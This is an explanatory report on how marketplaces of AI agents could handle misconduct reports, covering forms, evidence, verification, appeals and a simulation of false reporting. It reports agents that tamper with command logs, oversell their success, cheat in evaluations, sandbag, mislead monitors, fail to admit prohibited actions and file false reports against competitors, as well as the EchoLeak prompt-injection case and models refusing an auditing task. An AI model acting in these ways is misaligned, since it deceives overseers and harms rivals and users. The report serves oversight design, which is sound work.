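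When an agent's behaviour varies between attempts, a count of how often the problem occurred is more useful than the reporter's feeling of certainty. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre, Appel et al., 2025) proposes a standard template for reporting flaws and recommends that a report on a system's outputs state how often the bad output appears for relevant prompts. For example, a verifier can check the claim "The seller's agent made this offer on 3 of our 20 orders" order by order.

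Under the model clause, a declared conflict of interest doesn't make a report bad-faith, but it helps the verifier decide what to check. For example, if a rival reports fake reviews on Lumen's page, the verifier should consider whether the rival planted them. Falsely denying a conflict is risky because the platform knows which sellers compete and can often check.

The declaration of good faith has the least value when an AI agent makes it. Article 16 of the Digital Services Act provides for a statement of "bona fide belief" that the notice is "accurate and complete". A person who has to sign this may reconsider. A language model will add the sentence to any report if the form requires it, so the declaration matters mainly because the operator can agree to be bound by it when registering. Narrow statements such as "the log is unedited" are better than general ones because evidence can contradict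 them. The requirement that a notice be "complete" is also worth copying. If Lumen's agent withdrew its offer in message 8, a report that stopped at message 7 would be accurate but misleading.

The 2025 template comes with guidelines on a different kind of good faith, which concerns how a researcher looks for flaws, whatever the researcher believes about them. The guidelines include doing no harm to users, safeguarding privacy and reporting responsibly, according to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025). Agents need such standards too. B-207 could have talked Lumen's agent into making the offer, or found it by breaking into another customer's messages, so B-207's declaration covers how the offer came about.

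### Evidence about agents, and who holds it

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the evidence about an agent's conduct into three kinds. Activity logs record the agent's standing instructions, users' requests, the web pages it read, its written reasoning and its actions. System documentation covers the model version, its settings and any recent changes. Tool information covers the browsers, accounts and services the agent used, what it could do with them and any errors that occurred.

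In the lamp case, the activity log might show that Lumen's operator had told the agent to raise its rating by any means. A record of changes might show that the offers began after an update, and tool information would show whether the agent could issue refunds without approval. Pustozerova and colleagues would add a record of everything written to the agent's memory, because an attacker may have planted an instruction there in an earlier session.

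Most of this evidence helps explain why an agent broke a rule, which is the question Ezell and colleagues set out to answer. A platform may need this evidence to choose a fair penalty, but can often establish the violation with much less. For example, message 7 is enough to show that Lumen's agent offered money for a review.

A peer could rarely supply the rest anyway, because developers and operators hold the logs, which can contain customers' personal data and trade secrets. Even specialists who study a well-known incident may not see them. In 2025, security researchers disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a malicious email with hidden instructions extract confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could conclude from public information that Copilot's safeguards had failed to filter the email, but not whether the model had mistaken the instructions for a user's request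 or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway.

Logs may also be gone by the time anyone needs them. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic stored business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers opt for no storage. The EU's AI Act will require at least six months of logs for systems it classes as high-risk, but the EU has postponed those requirements until December 2027 at the earliest, and an ordinary shopping agent would probably not be covered. A platform should therefore order the accused agent's operator to preserve its logs as soon as a credible report arrives.

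A second record often exists elsewhere. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) notes that the company that deploys an agent and the providers of its tools can each keep logs. If Lumen's operator deleted its records, the payment service would still have a record of any refund. The marketplace would also have records of agents' messages and listings, because agents send and post them through it.

The reporter needs to identify the right record but doesn't need to supply a copy. In OpenAI's feedback process, human users can include a conversation's ID so that the company can find the logs. FLARE-AI, a reporting form that Longpre and colleagues built, has an optional field for a session identifier for the same purpose.

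The verifier should read the accused agent's logs without passing them to the reporter. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker might cause an incident just to force the victim to disclose confidential information in the report. A competitor could get such information even more easily, by filing an accusation and waiting to receive Lumen's pricing instructions.

### Five existing rules compared

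Existing rules differ most in how they treat an incomplete report. Bugcrowd's *Code of Conduct* governs people who look for security flaws in companies' software, often for a reward. The company Enkrypt AI runs the Agent Incident Registry, which catalogues incidents that involve AI agents. The registry's *Submit an incident* (2026) sets out what it needs from a contributor. A third example is Open Agent Registry's *agent DNS Abuse Policy* (2026), written for the proposed .agent internet domain.

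| Rule | What people report | Contents | If something is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 16 (in force) | Illegal content, to the service that hosts it | Reasons; exact location; name and email address; statement of bona fide belief | The host may not count as knowing about the content |
| AI flaw report template (proposed in 2025) | Flaws in general-purpose AI systems | System; timestamps; description; steps to reproduce; policy violated; tags | Some fields are optional, and others fill in automatically |
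| Bugcrowd (in force) | Security flaws in software | Full description; proof of concept; replication steps | Bugcrowd closes the report, and the finder must resubmit it |
| Agent Incident Registry (in operation) | Incidents and vulnerabilities involving AI agents | A source that the registry can fetch; what happened; contact details | The registry quarantines what it cannot verify |
| Open Agent Registry (not yet in force) | Phishing, malware and similar abuse of domain names | Domain name; what the reporter saw and when; any evidence it can share | The registry may take longer to act |

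All five were designed for human reporters, and Bugcrowd's strictness suits its setting better than it would suit a market of agents. The rule partly responds to researchers who file vague placeholders to claim a finding before they have documented it. A software flaw also usually stays in place until somebody fixes it, so its finder can demonstrate it again, but B-207 received one improper offer and may never receive another. Bugcrowd's rule on AI tools transfers more easily. Researchers must personally check any report they wrote with such a tool, and Bugcrowd may reject one that no human has reviewed.

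Article 16 requires hosts to make it easy to submit a notice with all four elements. A notice counts as giving the host knowledge of the content if a diligent host could recognise the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". A host that has this knowledge and fails to act quickly can lose its protection from liability, so a precise notice gives the host a reason to act quickly that a vague one does not. A marketplace could imitate this incentive by promising a decision within two days on any report whose evidence it can open and read immediately.

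The Agent Incident Registry puts the least trust in the reporter's own words. It adds a record only after its staff have retrieved the source themselves and copied a sentence from it that confirms the incident. It also distinguishes cases in which an agent harmed someone from demonstrations that it could, which Agent Incident Registry (2026) calls its "defining discipline". But a source shows only that somebody published the claim. A company could post an accusation against a rival on a website and then submit the link. The registry's preference for court filings, vendors' advisories and researchers' write-ups reduces this risk, but no such document is likely to exist for a private message about lamps.

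### The cost of strictness

The forms that Longpre and colleagues surveyed have between 4 and about 20 required fields. In their consultations, people who file reports wanted fewer fields, while people who receive them wanted more. The FLARE-AI reporting system has six required fields and up to 30 in all, and it shows the optional ones only when earlier answers make them relevant. Nobody has yet measured whether this design brings in more or better reports. The system launched as a demonstration in July 2026, when it could deliver reports to only a few organisations (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*).

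A required field deters careless reporters, but it also excludes honest ones that lack the information. Its effect on the mix of reports depends on which group it excludes more:

odds that a report is true, after = odds before × (share of true reports that pass ÷ share of false reports that pass)

Suppose a platform receives 600 true reports and 400 false ones, then starts requiring a log extract with each report. If half of the true reports and 20% of the false ones include an extract, the platform is left with 300 true reports and 80 false ones. The share of true reports rises from 60% to 79%, but the platform loses half of the reports of real violations.

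Now suppose the agents filing false reports can write convincing log extracts, and 90% of their false reports pass. The platform is left with 300 true reports and 360 false ones, so only 45% are true. The requirement has made the reports less reliable, because honest agents found it harder to meet than liars did.

A person has to spend time describing an incident in detail, and a liar risks contradicting himself. A language model can fill any text box with plausible detail in seconds, which is the main difference between designing a form for people and designing one for language models. Longer forms therefore do little to stop a dishonest agent, and they won't stop floods of machine-written reports either.

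Required fields can lead agents to make false statements without intending to lie. If a form demands an exact time and the agent didn't record one, the model may guess, and a wrong guess sends the verifier to the wrong record. A verifier can still work with a report that leaves the time blank. Security researchers who tested early versions of FLARE-AI wanted an "unknown" option for questions that need specialist knowledge, but they didn't want the form to encourage people to choose it. Forms for agents should offer this option in every field except those for the accused account and where the verifier should look.

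### Evidence the platform can fetch

A requirement helps most when a false report is unlikely to meet it. Suppose the platform in the example drops the log extract and instead requires a link to a message, listing or review that it can open itself. If the linked item supports 80% of the true reports and 5% of the false ones, the platform is left with 480 true reports and 20 false ones, so 96% are true. The figures are invented, but the reason for the improvement is general. A reporter can easily write a false description of message 7 but can't change the platform's record of it.

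The platform's own records of messages, payments and account activity deserve the most weight. A public page that the platform fetches is weaker evidence, because the owner may have edited it since the report or may show different versions to different visitors. Records from an outside service, such as a payment provider, are useful because the provider usually has no stake in the dispute. Logs from either party deserve less weight, because an operator could edit them and, as Pustozerova and colleagues note, so could the agent itself. The verifier can use the reporter's description to decide where to look, but should give it almost no weight as proof.

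Evidence can mislead even when the platform fetches it. Anybody can see ten identical reviews on Lumen's page, but a competitor may have paid for them in order to report them. The platform has to check separately who wrote them, for example by comparing the reviewers' accounts, payments and network addresses. So a form should distinguish between evidence that something happened and evidence that the accused agent did it.

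Pages also change between the observation and the report. A platform could offer agents a capture command that takes the address of a suspicious listing and immediately saves a copy with the platform's own timestamp. The agent can then take a day to decide whether to file. This uses some of the platform's storage, but the platform no longer has to trust a screenshot.

Conduct outside the platform is harder to prove. If Lumen's agent made its offer by email, the marketplace has no copy. The full message headers may help, since many mail servers add a cryptographic signature that shows which domain sent the message and whether anyone has changed it. For a telephone call or a message on a service that keeps no records, the platform may have only the two agents' conflicting accounts. It should still accept such a report, because several independent ones could justify a closer look at the seller,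 but it should not remove a seller based on a single report of this kind.

### A form with three tiers

A platform that holds every report to the same standard of completeness must choose between losing true reports and acting on weak ones. It can avoid this by accepting reports of different strength and limiting what each can lead to. Under the .agent policy, which has a simple version of this idea, the registry plans to accept anonymous reports, judge them on their evidence, and choose a measure proportionate to the conduct and the evidence. The scheme below is a more detailed proposal that nobody has tested among AI agents.

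| Tier | What it must contain | The most it can lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Tip | The accused account and where to look | A check by the platform |
| Report | Also the reporter's signed identity, the rule, what it observed and a link or record number | A warning, or the temporary hiding of one listing or message |
| Formal complaint | Also a statement of interests, confirmation from the reporter's operator, and evidence that the platform has retrieved or confirmed | Suspension or removal, after the accused agent has had a chance to respond |

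An agent with partial access can file a tip containing only "see order 88213, message 7". If the platform opens the message and finds the offer, it has better evidence than most complete reports would contain. It can then open a formal complaint in its own name without further help from the agent. The maximum sanction therefore depends on the evidence in the file, regardless of who found it or how long and well written the report is.

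The number of reports should not raise a case to a higher tier. Fifty tips without evidence still leave the case without evidence, and they may all come from one operator. They can be a reason to look at the case sooner.

Hiding an item even temporarily can do serious damage if a rival times its report for the busiest shopping day of the year. The platform should open the linked evidence before it hides anything, and it should restore the item after, say, 48 hours unless the check has confirmed the violation. In urgent cases, such as when an agent appears to be sending malware to customers, the platform may have to block its messages on a tip alone, but the same time limit should apply.

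The Digital Services Act also sorts notices, but by who sends them. Online platforms must give priority to notices from "trusted flaggers", organisations that a national regulator has recognised for their expertise, independence from platforms and accuracy. The regulator can suspend a flagger while investigating it for sending many imprecise or inaccurate notices. An agent's past accuracy could similarly move its reports up the queue, but it should not replace evidence, because an agent could file 50 accurate reports about trivial violations to gain credibility for one false report about a major competitor.

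Reporters should also be able to start with a tip and add to it later. The Shared AI Findings Exchange, a draft scheme for companies to report security incidents involving AI agents, works this way. Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) presents it as a confidential system for learning from incidents rather than assigning blame. A company would file an initial report within four business days, publish preliminary facts within 30 days where appropriate and describe its repairs within 90, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*. An agent in a market needs much shorter deadlines. It could file a tip within minutes, while it can still capture the page, and then have a week to identify the rule, disclose its interests and provide its operator's confirmation.

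## Checking a report and hearing the accused agent

Once B-207 has filed its report about Lumen Lamps, the marketplace has to decide whether the accusation is true. The procedure proposed here has seven steps. The platform checks that the report contains enough information to investigate, merges it with other reports of the same conduct, fetches the evidence itself, hears the accused agent or its operator, decides, gives reasons and allows an appeal. The steps that take the least work come first, so that Lumen's operator never has to answer a complaint that the platform could have dismissed by reading message 7. Nobody has tested the full sequence on AI agents.

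### Screening reports, and what happened at curl

A program can do the first step instantly, because it only has to confirm that the report names an account and a place to look. If either is missing, the platform returns the report and explains what to add. A returned report should not count against the reporter.

Screening can't detect a well-written but made-up report. The curl project, which maintains a free data-transfer program with billions of installations, learned this from human reporters who used language models. From April 2019 it paid people who reported security flaws through the platform HackerOne. By early 2024 it had received 415 reports, of which 64 described real vulnerabilities and 77 other useful bugs, according to CNews' *Разработчик суперпопулярной утилиты для Linux перестал выплачивать деньги* (2026). The remaining 66% were useless, but the developers had to check each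 one by hand.

Language models then made such reports easier to write and slower to dismiss. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, examined one in his talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026). The function named in the report did not exist, the crash did not happen, and the debugging session included as proof was made up. The report would still have passed any test of completeness. In January 2026 Stenberg said that the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had fallen from over 15% to under 5%, according to *curl возобновляет приём отчётов об уязвимостях после месячного перерыва* (2026).

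That month, seven reports arrived within 16 hours. ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions* (2026) recounts that some described real bugs but none described a vulnerability. The curl project stopped paying for reports at the end of January. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* (2026), the project said the bounty gave people too strong an incentive to make up problems "in bad faith".

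Invented reports are now rare at curl. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, calls the AI-assisted reports he receives "typically accurate and correct", though much too wordy. But so many arrive that the project accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026, to let its maintainers rest. Each report takes hours or days to assess, and the better ones take longer. Since 26 October, curl has told people to post low- and medium-severity flaws on its public bug tracker and has reserved the private channel for serious ones. Stenberg (2026) reports in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that more than 90% of submissions in recent years fell below that threshold.

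How much ending the bounty helped is unclear, because AI tools for finding bugs improved over the same months. For a marketplace, the more useful lesson may be that accurate reports can also overwhelm the people who check them, so the platform should sort reports by severity before checking them. It shouldn't copy curl's public tracker, because although discussing a minor software bug openly does little harm, Lumen could lose customers over a public accusation before anyone had looked at message 7.

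### Many reports, one mistake

The second step is to merge duplicate reports. Stenberg points out that curl receives duplicates partly because several people run the same tools on the same code. A market of AI agents has the same problem, since agents from different operators may run on the same model and read a listing the same way.

Suppose 20 agents report Lumen for advertising a lamp as "daylight quality", which they all take for a false technical claim. If they share a misreading, their 20 reports contain little more information than one. Survey statisticians correct for this kind of overlap by calculating an effective sample size:

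effective number of reports = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of reports and r is the correlation between the reporters' errors, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). With a correlation of 0.5, the 20 reports count as 20 / 10.5, or about 1.9 independent reports. More reports would add little, because the result can't exceed 1/r, which is 2 here. The same arithmetic applies to the agents that judge a case. With the same correlation, a seven-member jury like the one at Agentries counts as 1.75 independent jurors.

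The correlation r must be between the agents' errors, because agents that correctly report the same violation will agree even if they share no fault. A platform can estimate r from decided cases by comparing how often two agents were wrong about the same item with how often that would happen by chance. Until it has enough cases, it could count all reports from one operator as a single report, and give little extra weight to further reports from agents that run on the same model.

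The discount applies to opinions about a single item. If 20 buyers' agents each received a refund offer in their own order, the platform has 20 messages to open, even though the agents are identical. When the platform merges reports, it should therefore keep every separate item they identify.

Many agents can pile on to one target without coordinating. *Safe and Ethical Open-Source Agent Architectures* (Di Maio, 2026) describes how separately configured agents may respond in similar ways to the same trigger, such as a flagged account. A hidden instruction in a web page could also turn many agents against one target. The text is a discussion draft for community groups of the W3C, the web standards body. It has no official standing and gives no measurements.

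Di Maio proposes that the gateway through which agents reach the outside world should watch for many actions against one target within a short time. If the number passed a threshold, the gateway would pause the actions and alert the agents' owners. A marketplace could similarly check where a sudden cluster of reports came from before acting on it. But it shouldn't discard the cluster, because a seller that cheats hundreds of customers in a day would also cause one. Checking the evidence behind ten of the reports, chosen at random, would usually show whether they are genuine.

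Agents may also pick up an accusation from one another. For *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make a small group of agents with email, chat and lasting memory fail. In one of the eleven main case studies, agents shared a defamatory accusation with each other. The study aimed to show that such failures can happen, so it gives no rate for them. Shapira and colleagues also didn't follow the security recommendations for OpenClaw, the software they used, which warn against letting untrusted people message an agent directly.

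Agreement among these agents would have proved little, because all four agents on one chat server ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and both agents on the other ran on Claude Opus 4.6. If three agents on the first server had repeated an accusation made by the fourth, a platform that counted reporters would have counted four, even though they all ran on the same model and the accusation came from one agent.

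A report form should ask whether the reporter saw the conduct or heard about it. The platform can then trace second-hand reports to their origin and count that origin only once. Published accusations need the same treatment, because an agent could post an article accusing a rival, and another agent could then cite it in good faith as independent evidence.

### Fetching the evidence

The platform should secure the evidence before it tells the accused agent about the report, starting by making copies that neither the agent nor its operator can change.

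Agents sometimes tamper with records. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to an investigation cited in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026), some of them developed ways to make a log of their commands appear to show different actions. In the paper's theoretical model, even rare audits deter misconduct if the evidence survives attempts to hide it and the agent can't learn in advance which actions the overseer will audit. If an agent can erase the evidence, more auditing mainly leads it to hide its remaining violations better.

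A verifier can also receive too much evidence. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) artificially lengthened the records of agents making bank transfers. Once the records passed 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), standard AI monitors rated innocent records as more suspicious than malicious ones. The result comes from a single type of task, but it is a reason to give the verifier message 7 and the conversation around it rather than everything Lumen's agent has written.

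### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a very accurate verifier reads 10,000 runs, each the record of one agent doing one task, and 1% of them contain a violation. The verifier catches 98% of the violations and wrongly flags 2% of the runs without one. It will flag 98 of the 100 runs with a violation and 198 of the 9,900 without. Only 98 of the 296 flagged runs, about one in three, contain a violation.

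The result depends heavily on how common violations are. The table uses the same verifier and the same 10,000 runs throughout.

| Runs with a violation | True flags | False flags | Share of flagged runs that are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 200 | 5% |
| 1% | 98 | 198 | 33% |
| 2% | 196 | 196 | 50% |
| 10% | 980 | 180 | 84% |

Recent measurements of misconduct by AI agents range from about 2% to 14%. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely oversold their success in around 2% of them and severely evaded monitoring in a similar share. In cybersecurity tests by the UK AI Security Institute, five leading models cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* (2026). The two studies define misconduct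 differently and neither covers a marketplace, so a platform would have to estimate its own rate, and probably a separate one for each rule.

*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) tested current AI auditors on MALT, a collection of agent records published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. According to METR (2025), MALT contains 10,919 records from 21 models on 403 software and research tasks, and people reviewed 2,690 of them by hand. In some runs the agents misbehaved unprompted, and in others METR had told them to. Hall and Thompson gave the labelled records to five auditors: GPT-5, GPT-5 nano, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

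At a false positive rate of 5%, the best auditors caught nearly all reward hacking (cheating to get a good score) and around 80% of sandbagging (hiding an ability). OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* gives figures of 98% for GPT-5 on reward hacking and 71–81% for sandbagging. It also cites 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches.

That last ratio depends on how common violations are. At a 98% catch rate and a 5% false positive rate, it corresponds to violations in a little over 3% of runs. If 1% of runs contained a violation, the same auditor would raise about five false alarms for every real catch. Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are very useful for estimating how common misconduct is, but don't seem feasible where a platform must catch nearly every case.

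The tests may also be easier than the cases a marketplace would see. In one, a model had rewritten the function that scored its work so that it always passed, which leaves an obvious trace. A verifier can't decide whether "daylight quality" is misleading by finding an altered line of code. Most of the sandbagging was also artificial, because researchers had instructed a model to sabotage its task and then deleted the instruction from its reasoning. Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to do the auditing, so a platform also needs a rule for refusals. The platform should record the case as unchecked and pass it to another verifier.

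### Why a report helps

These figures describe a verifier that searches through everything. A report narrows the search, which makes a confirmation much more likely to be right. Suppose the platform receives 1,000 reports and 600 are true, as in the earlier example about log extracts. The verifier that catches 98% of true reports and wrongly flags 2% of false ones would confirm 588 true reports and 8 false ones, so about 99% of its confirmations would be right.

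That is probably too optimistic, because innocent agents that get reported look more suspicious than most innocent agents. Either something about their conduct looked wrong, or a rival chose an incident that would look wrong. If the verifier errs on 30% of these cases, it will confirm 120 false reports, and the share of confirmations that are correct will fall to 83%. If agents start reporting everything they find slightly odd, the share of true reports will drop towards the rate in the whole market, and the advantage will disappear.

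A platform should therefore test its verifier on innocent agents with bad results. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) counts false alarms on honest failures separately from those on honest successes, and its main criterion allows the monitor to flag at most 20% of the honest failures. The study also compares a monitor given only the task and the agent's final report with one given the complete log kept by the host computer. In a marketplace, the equivalent test would include both sellers whose parcels a courier lost and sellers that never sent any.

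People can check only a few of the flags. Human reviewers at Anthropic read roughly thirty summaries of internal coding agents' work a week, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026). At that pace, the 296 flags in the first example would take about ten weeks. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) notes that security analysts already receive thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and that 71% of security operations centre staff report burnout. If a platform sends every flag to a person, reviewers will soon approve flags without reading them.

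### Temporary measures before a decision

Sometimes a platform can't wait for the end of the procedure. It can compare the harm that a temporary measure would prevent if the accused agent is guilty, H, with the harm it would do if the agent is innocent, C. If p is the probability of guilt, the measure is worthwhile when

p × H > (1 − p) × C

If one in three flagged agents is guilty, H must be more than twice C. Blocking a file that appears to steal customers' passwords easily meets this test. Suspending a lamp seller over one refund offer probably does not, since a few more biased reviews would do limited damage and the platform can delete them later.

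A narrower measure lowers C and keeps most of H. For 48 hours, the marketplace could require Lumen's operator to approve every refund offer while the agent continues to sell lamps. Di Maio similarly suggests that in emergencies, agents keep running but need their owners to confirm every outgoing action. A hold on a disputed payment is also easy to reverse.

Every measure needs an end date, and the platform should immediately tell the operator what it has restricted and why. To extend a measure, the platform should have to point to evidence it has found since the first order, so that a slow investigation doesn't become a punishment.

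### Hearing the accused agent

The operator should receive the rule, the message or listing concerned, and the evidence, usually without the reporter's name. The operator may know things that aren't in the records. For example, Lumen's operator might prove that someone stole the agent's password, or that B-207 asked for the refund offer earlier by email.

The accused agent can also answer within seconds, but its answer is weak evidence. When the UK AI Security Institute asked models about prohibited actions they had taken in its cybersecurity tests, the models didn't consistently admit to them. The Decoder reports that they described their behaviour as wrong in fewer than half of the cases and often presented it as permitted. A sincere misunderstanding of the rules could produce the same answers as an attempt to deceive.

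Admissions also need care, because language models tend to agree with whoever has spoken. A question such as "Why did you offer this customer a bribe?" may lead an agent that offered no bribe to apologize. A better question is "What did you offer in return for a review on order 88213, and where is it recorded?" The verifier can check the answer against the order. It should also check promises, because in several of the cases studied by Shapira and colleagues, agents reported that they had completed a task when the state of the computer showed otherwise. If the accused agent says "We have stopped the offers," the platform can read its later messages to check.

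The verifier should examine the record before it reads the defence. Hall and Thompson recount that METR used AI agents to investigate the Hugging Face incident and found that one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, would often "uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" it was reviewing. Human reviewers also tend to accept an agent's explanation when they receive it together with the agent's code, according to the analysis by the University of Oxford and SaferAI that Help Net Security describes. A verifier can write down a provisional finding from the record alone, then read the defence and note any changes to that finding.

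Three working days seems a reasonable time for an operator to reply, though a small business may need longer. If the operator doesn't reply, the platform can decide on the evidence it has, but it should not treat silence as a confession, because the message may have reached an inbox that nobody reads.

### Deciding the case and giving reasons

The platform should base its decision on conduct that the evidence shows. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of engineering work by AI agents, offers a usable standard. Its audit counts an attempt to cheat only when an agent carried out an action and the commands show its purpose. Blocked attempts count as well. An agent's written reasoning can support a finding but is never required, because the amount revealed varies widely between models. Language models read every run, and people checked each finding against the commands, the instructions and the grader.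 Eleven borderline cases appear in the published data but don't count as cheating.

A verifier also needs a way to record that it doesn't know whether a report is true. The audit in *Occamy-1.0* (2026), which presents a model for AI agents, confirms a case only if it can link a specific action to manipulation of the evaluation. Cases with missing evidence stay marked as unknown until a person has reviewed them. A marketplace could likewise mark each report as confirmed, refuted or unresolved. An unresolved report wouldn't lead to a sanction or lower anybody's score, but the platform would keep it in case a second, independent report arrived.

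Refuting a report doesn't establish that the reporter acted in bad faith. Suppose 400 reports are false and 40 of those are lies. A rule that penalised every refuted report would punish nine honest reporters for each liar. Some reports are rejected without any judgement on the facts, as when a spam filter stopped the Philadelphia tip. If the platform suspects bad faith, it should open a separate case. The reporter is the accused in that second case and has the same right to see the evidence and answer it. The platform must then establish what B-207's records contained when it filed, rather than what Lumen's agent did.

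Stenberg has seen the harm that skipping this step can do. After he publicly ridiculed someone who had sent curl an AI-generated report, the two had a long discussion, and the person said the episode had ruined their professional life. ITPro reports that the conversation reminded him that such reporters are often ordinary people who have been misled and might learn from it. He still considers public ridicule one of the better ways to discourage people from reporting bugs they don't understand. A marketplace has less excuse for public ridicule because it can privately ask for an agent's logs.

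The reasons for a decision should be specific enough for the losing side to contest. For Lumen they could read: "Message 7 on order 88213 offered $15 for a five-star review, contrary to rule 6.2. The operator replied that the customer had asked for the offer. Neither the order's messages nor the email supplied by the operator contains such a request." The EU's Digital Services Act, which is in force for services used by people and businesses, similarly requires hosts that restrict content to state the facts, the rule or law, whether they used automated tools and how the user can object. The reporter needs reasons too, because under the model clause, repeating a rejected report is bad faith only after the platform has explained the rejection.

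### Appeals

Under the same Act, all but the smallest online platforms must let users complain about a decision for at least six months, free of charge. Both people who submitted a notice and people whose content the platform removed can complain. The platform can't decide complaints by automated means alone. Agentries gives an accused agent 24 hours and gives the reporter no appeal. Six months is probably longer than a marketplace of agents needs, but 24 hours is very short for an operator that first has to find out what its agent did. Fourteen days for both sides would be a workable compromise.

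An appeal is only useful if the second verifier makes different mistakes from the first. If every accused agent appealed, a second verifier with the same accuracy and independent errors would uphold about 4 of the 198 wrong decisions against innocent agents and clear about 2 of the 98 guilty agents. But if the second verifier runs on a similar model and repeats half of the first one's mistakes, 99 innocent agents would lose their appeals. The second verifier should therefore at least run on a different model, and it should see the evidence before it reads the first decision. A person should decide appeals against suspension or removal. The number of human reviews will stay manageable if the platform uses those sanctions sparingly.

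When an accused agent wins, lifting the sanction may not be enough. Lumen would also need its place in the search results and its reputation score restored, and the platform should send a correction to anyone it told about the alleged violation.

The share of appeals that succeed is a poor measure of how often the platform is wrong. Some operators won't bother to appeal a warning, and guilty ones may appeal every time if they lose nothing by it. The platform can get a better estimate by having a person recheck a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed, including dismissals. If 5 of 50 sampled sanctions turn out to be mistaken, the best estimate is that 10% of unappealed sanctions are wrong, though with so small a sample the true figure could be anywhere from about 3% to 22%.

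## What experiments show about false reports and penalties for them

Penalizing rejected reports could deter liars but also discourage honest reporters. In July 2026, Ye and Steinhardt compared several ways of handling this problem in simulated markets where language models competed, broke rules and reported each other. Their study is the most detailed evidence so far on penalties for false reports among AI agents.

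### Three simulated settings

In the marketing setting, each agent advertises a product on a social network and earns one point for every vote its post gets from 64 simulated users. In the chatbot setting, two services answer the same request and five simulated users pick the winner. In the fishery setting, companies decide how many fish to take from a shared lake. If they take too many, the stock collapses and nobody earns anything more. The agents' rules of conduct are adapted from Meta's advertising policies, OpenAI's usage policies and a United Nations code for responsible fishing.

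Each run lasted 15 rounds, with 16 to 64 agents in the marketing and chatbot settings and 4 to 20 in the fishery. The researchers ran each setting with eight random seeds. Half the agents were good and half were bad.

The researchers made bad agents in two ways. One was finetuning, in which they trained the model Qwen3-Next-80B further on 20,000 examples of bad advice and insecure code. None of these examples involved markets or reports, but earlier research had found that such narrow training can make a model misbehave in unrelated tasks. The finetuned agents represent agents that go wrong without anyone intending it. Their good counterparts received the same amount of training on good advice and secure code, so the extra training alone can't explain a difference between them.

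The prompted agents received instructions to misbehave, in three degrees. The mildest prompt told them to win at all costs and ignore ethics. The next added a hint that they could use the platform's enforcement system to get rid of competitors. The most explicit told them to do this by filing reports.

In each round, an agent could report any number of others, once each. The instructions told all agents that they had a responsibility to report violations and that a report might get its target banned. The instructions mentioned no penalty for false reports, and agents never found out who had reported whom or which reports the platform had confirmed.

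### What counted as a false report

A language model, GPT-5 mini, read the last three rounds of each agent's output and scored the latest round 0 (no violation), 0.5 (uncertain) or 1 (clear violation). A report counted as accurate if GPT-5 mini had scored the target 1, and false otherwise, regardless of the reason given in the report or what the reporter believed. The study therefore measures false reports rather than bad-faith ones.

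GPT-5 mini also missed violations. Ye and Steinhardt compared its verdicts on 2,263 agents with those of a more expensive judge, GPT-5.4, and the two agreed on 81–89% of agents, depending on the setting. Among the agents that GPT-5 mini had cleared, GPT-5.4 found violations by 13% of the marketing agents, 28% of the chatbot agents and 37% of the fishery agents. Some of the "false" reports were therefore probably true. These misses matter less when comparing good and bad agents, since the same model judged both.

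The agents' written reasoning gives better evidence of bad faith. GPT-5.4 searched 896 marketing transcripts for agents that linked a report to beating a rival. For example, one finetuned bad agent decided to report Agent 58 "because their product seems to be a direct competitor to mine". The bad agents did this far more often than the good ones. The true frequency may be higher, because written reasoning can be incomplete.

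### When false reports are free

The researchers first tried a rule they call Naive, which removes an agent as soon as it is reported. In the marketing and chatbot settings, the finetuned bad agents' reports were false much more often than the good agents' reports. The rule removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones, so it did little to enforce anything.

In the fishery, the same kind of agent filed mostly accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt take this as a sign of strategy. A marketing agent gains when any competitor is removed, even one that follows the rules, because the users' votes then go to those who remain. In the fishery, an agent gains most when companies that overfish are removed. The lake holds up to 3,000 fish, and the stock grows by at most 225 fish per round, when the lake is half full. Shared among 12 companies, that is fewer than 19 fish each, but a single company can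 take up to 100. Even a selfish agent therefore has a reason to report the greediest companies, which have usually broken the rule on sustainable fishing.

Another possible explanation is that fishery agents can see how much everyone has caught, which makes violations easier to spot there than in an advertisement or a chatbot's answer. Chance is a less likely explanation. GPT-5 mini flagged about the same share of agents in the chatbot setting (56%) as in the fishery (55%) in the sample used to check it, so random accusations would have been right about equally often in both.

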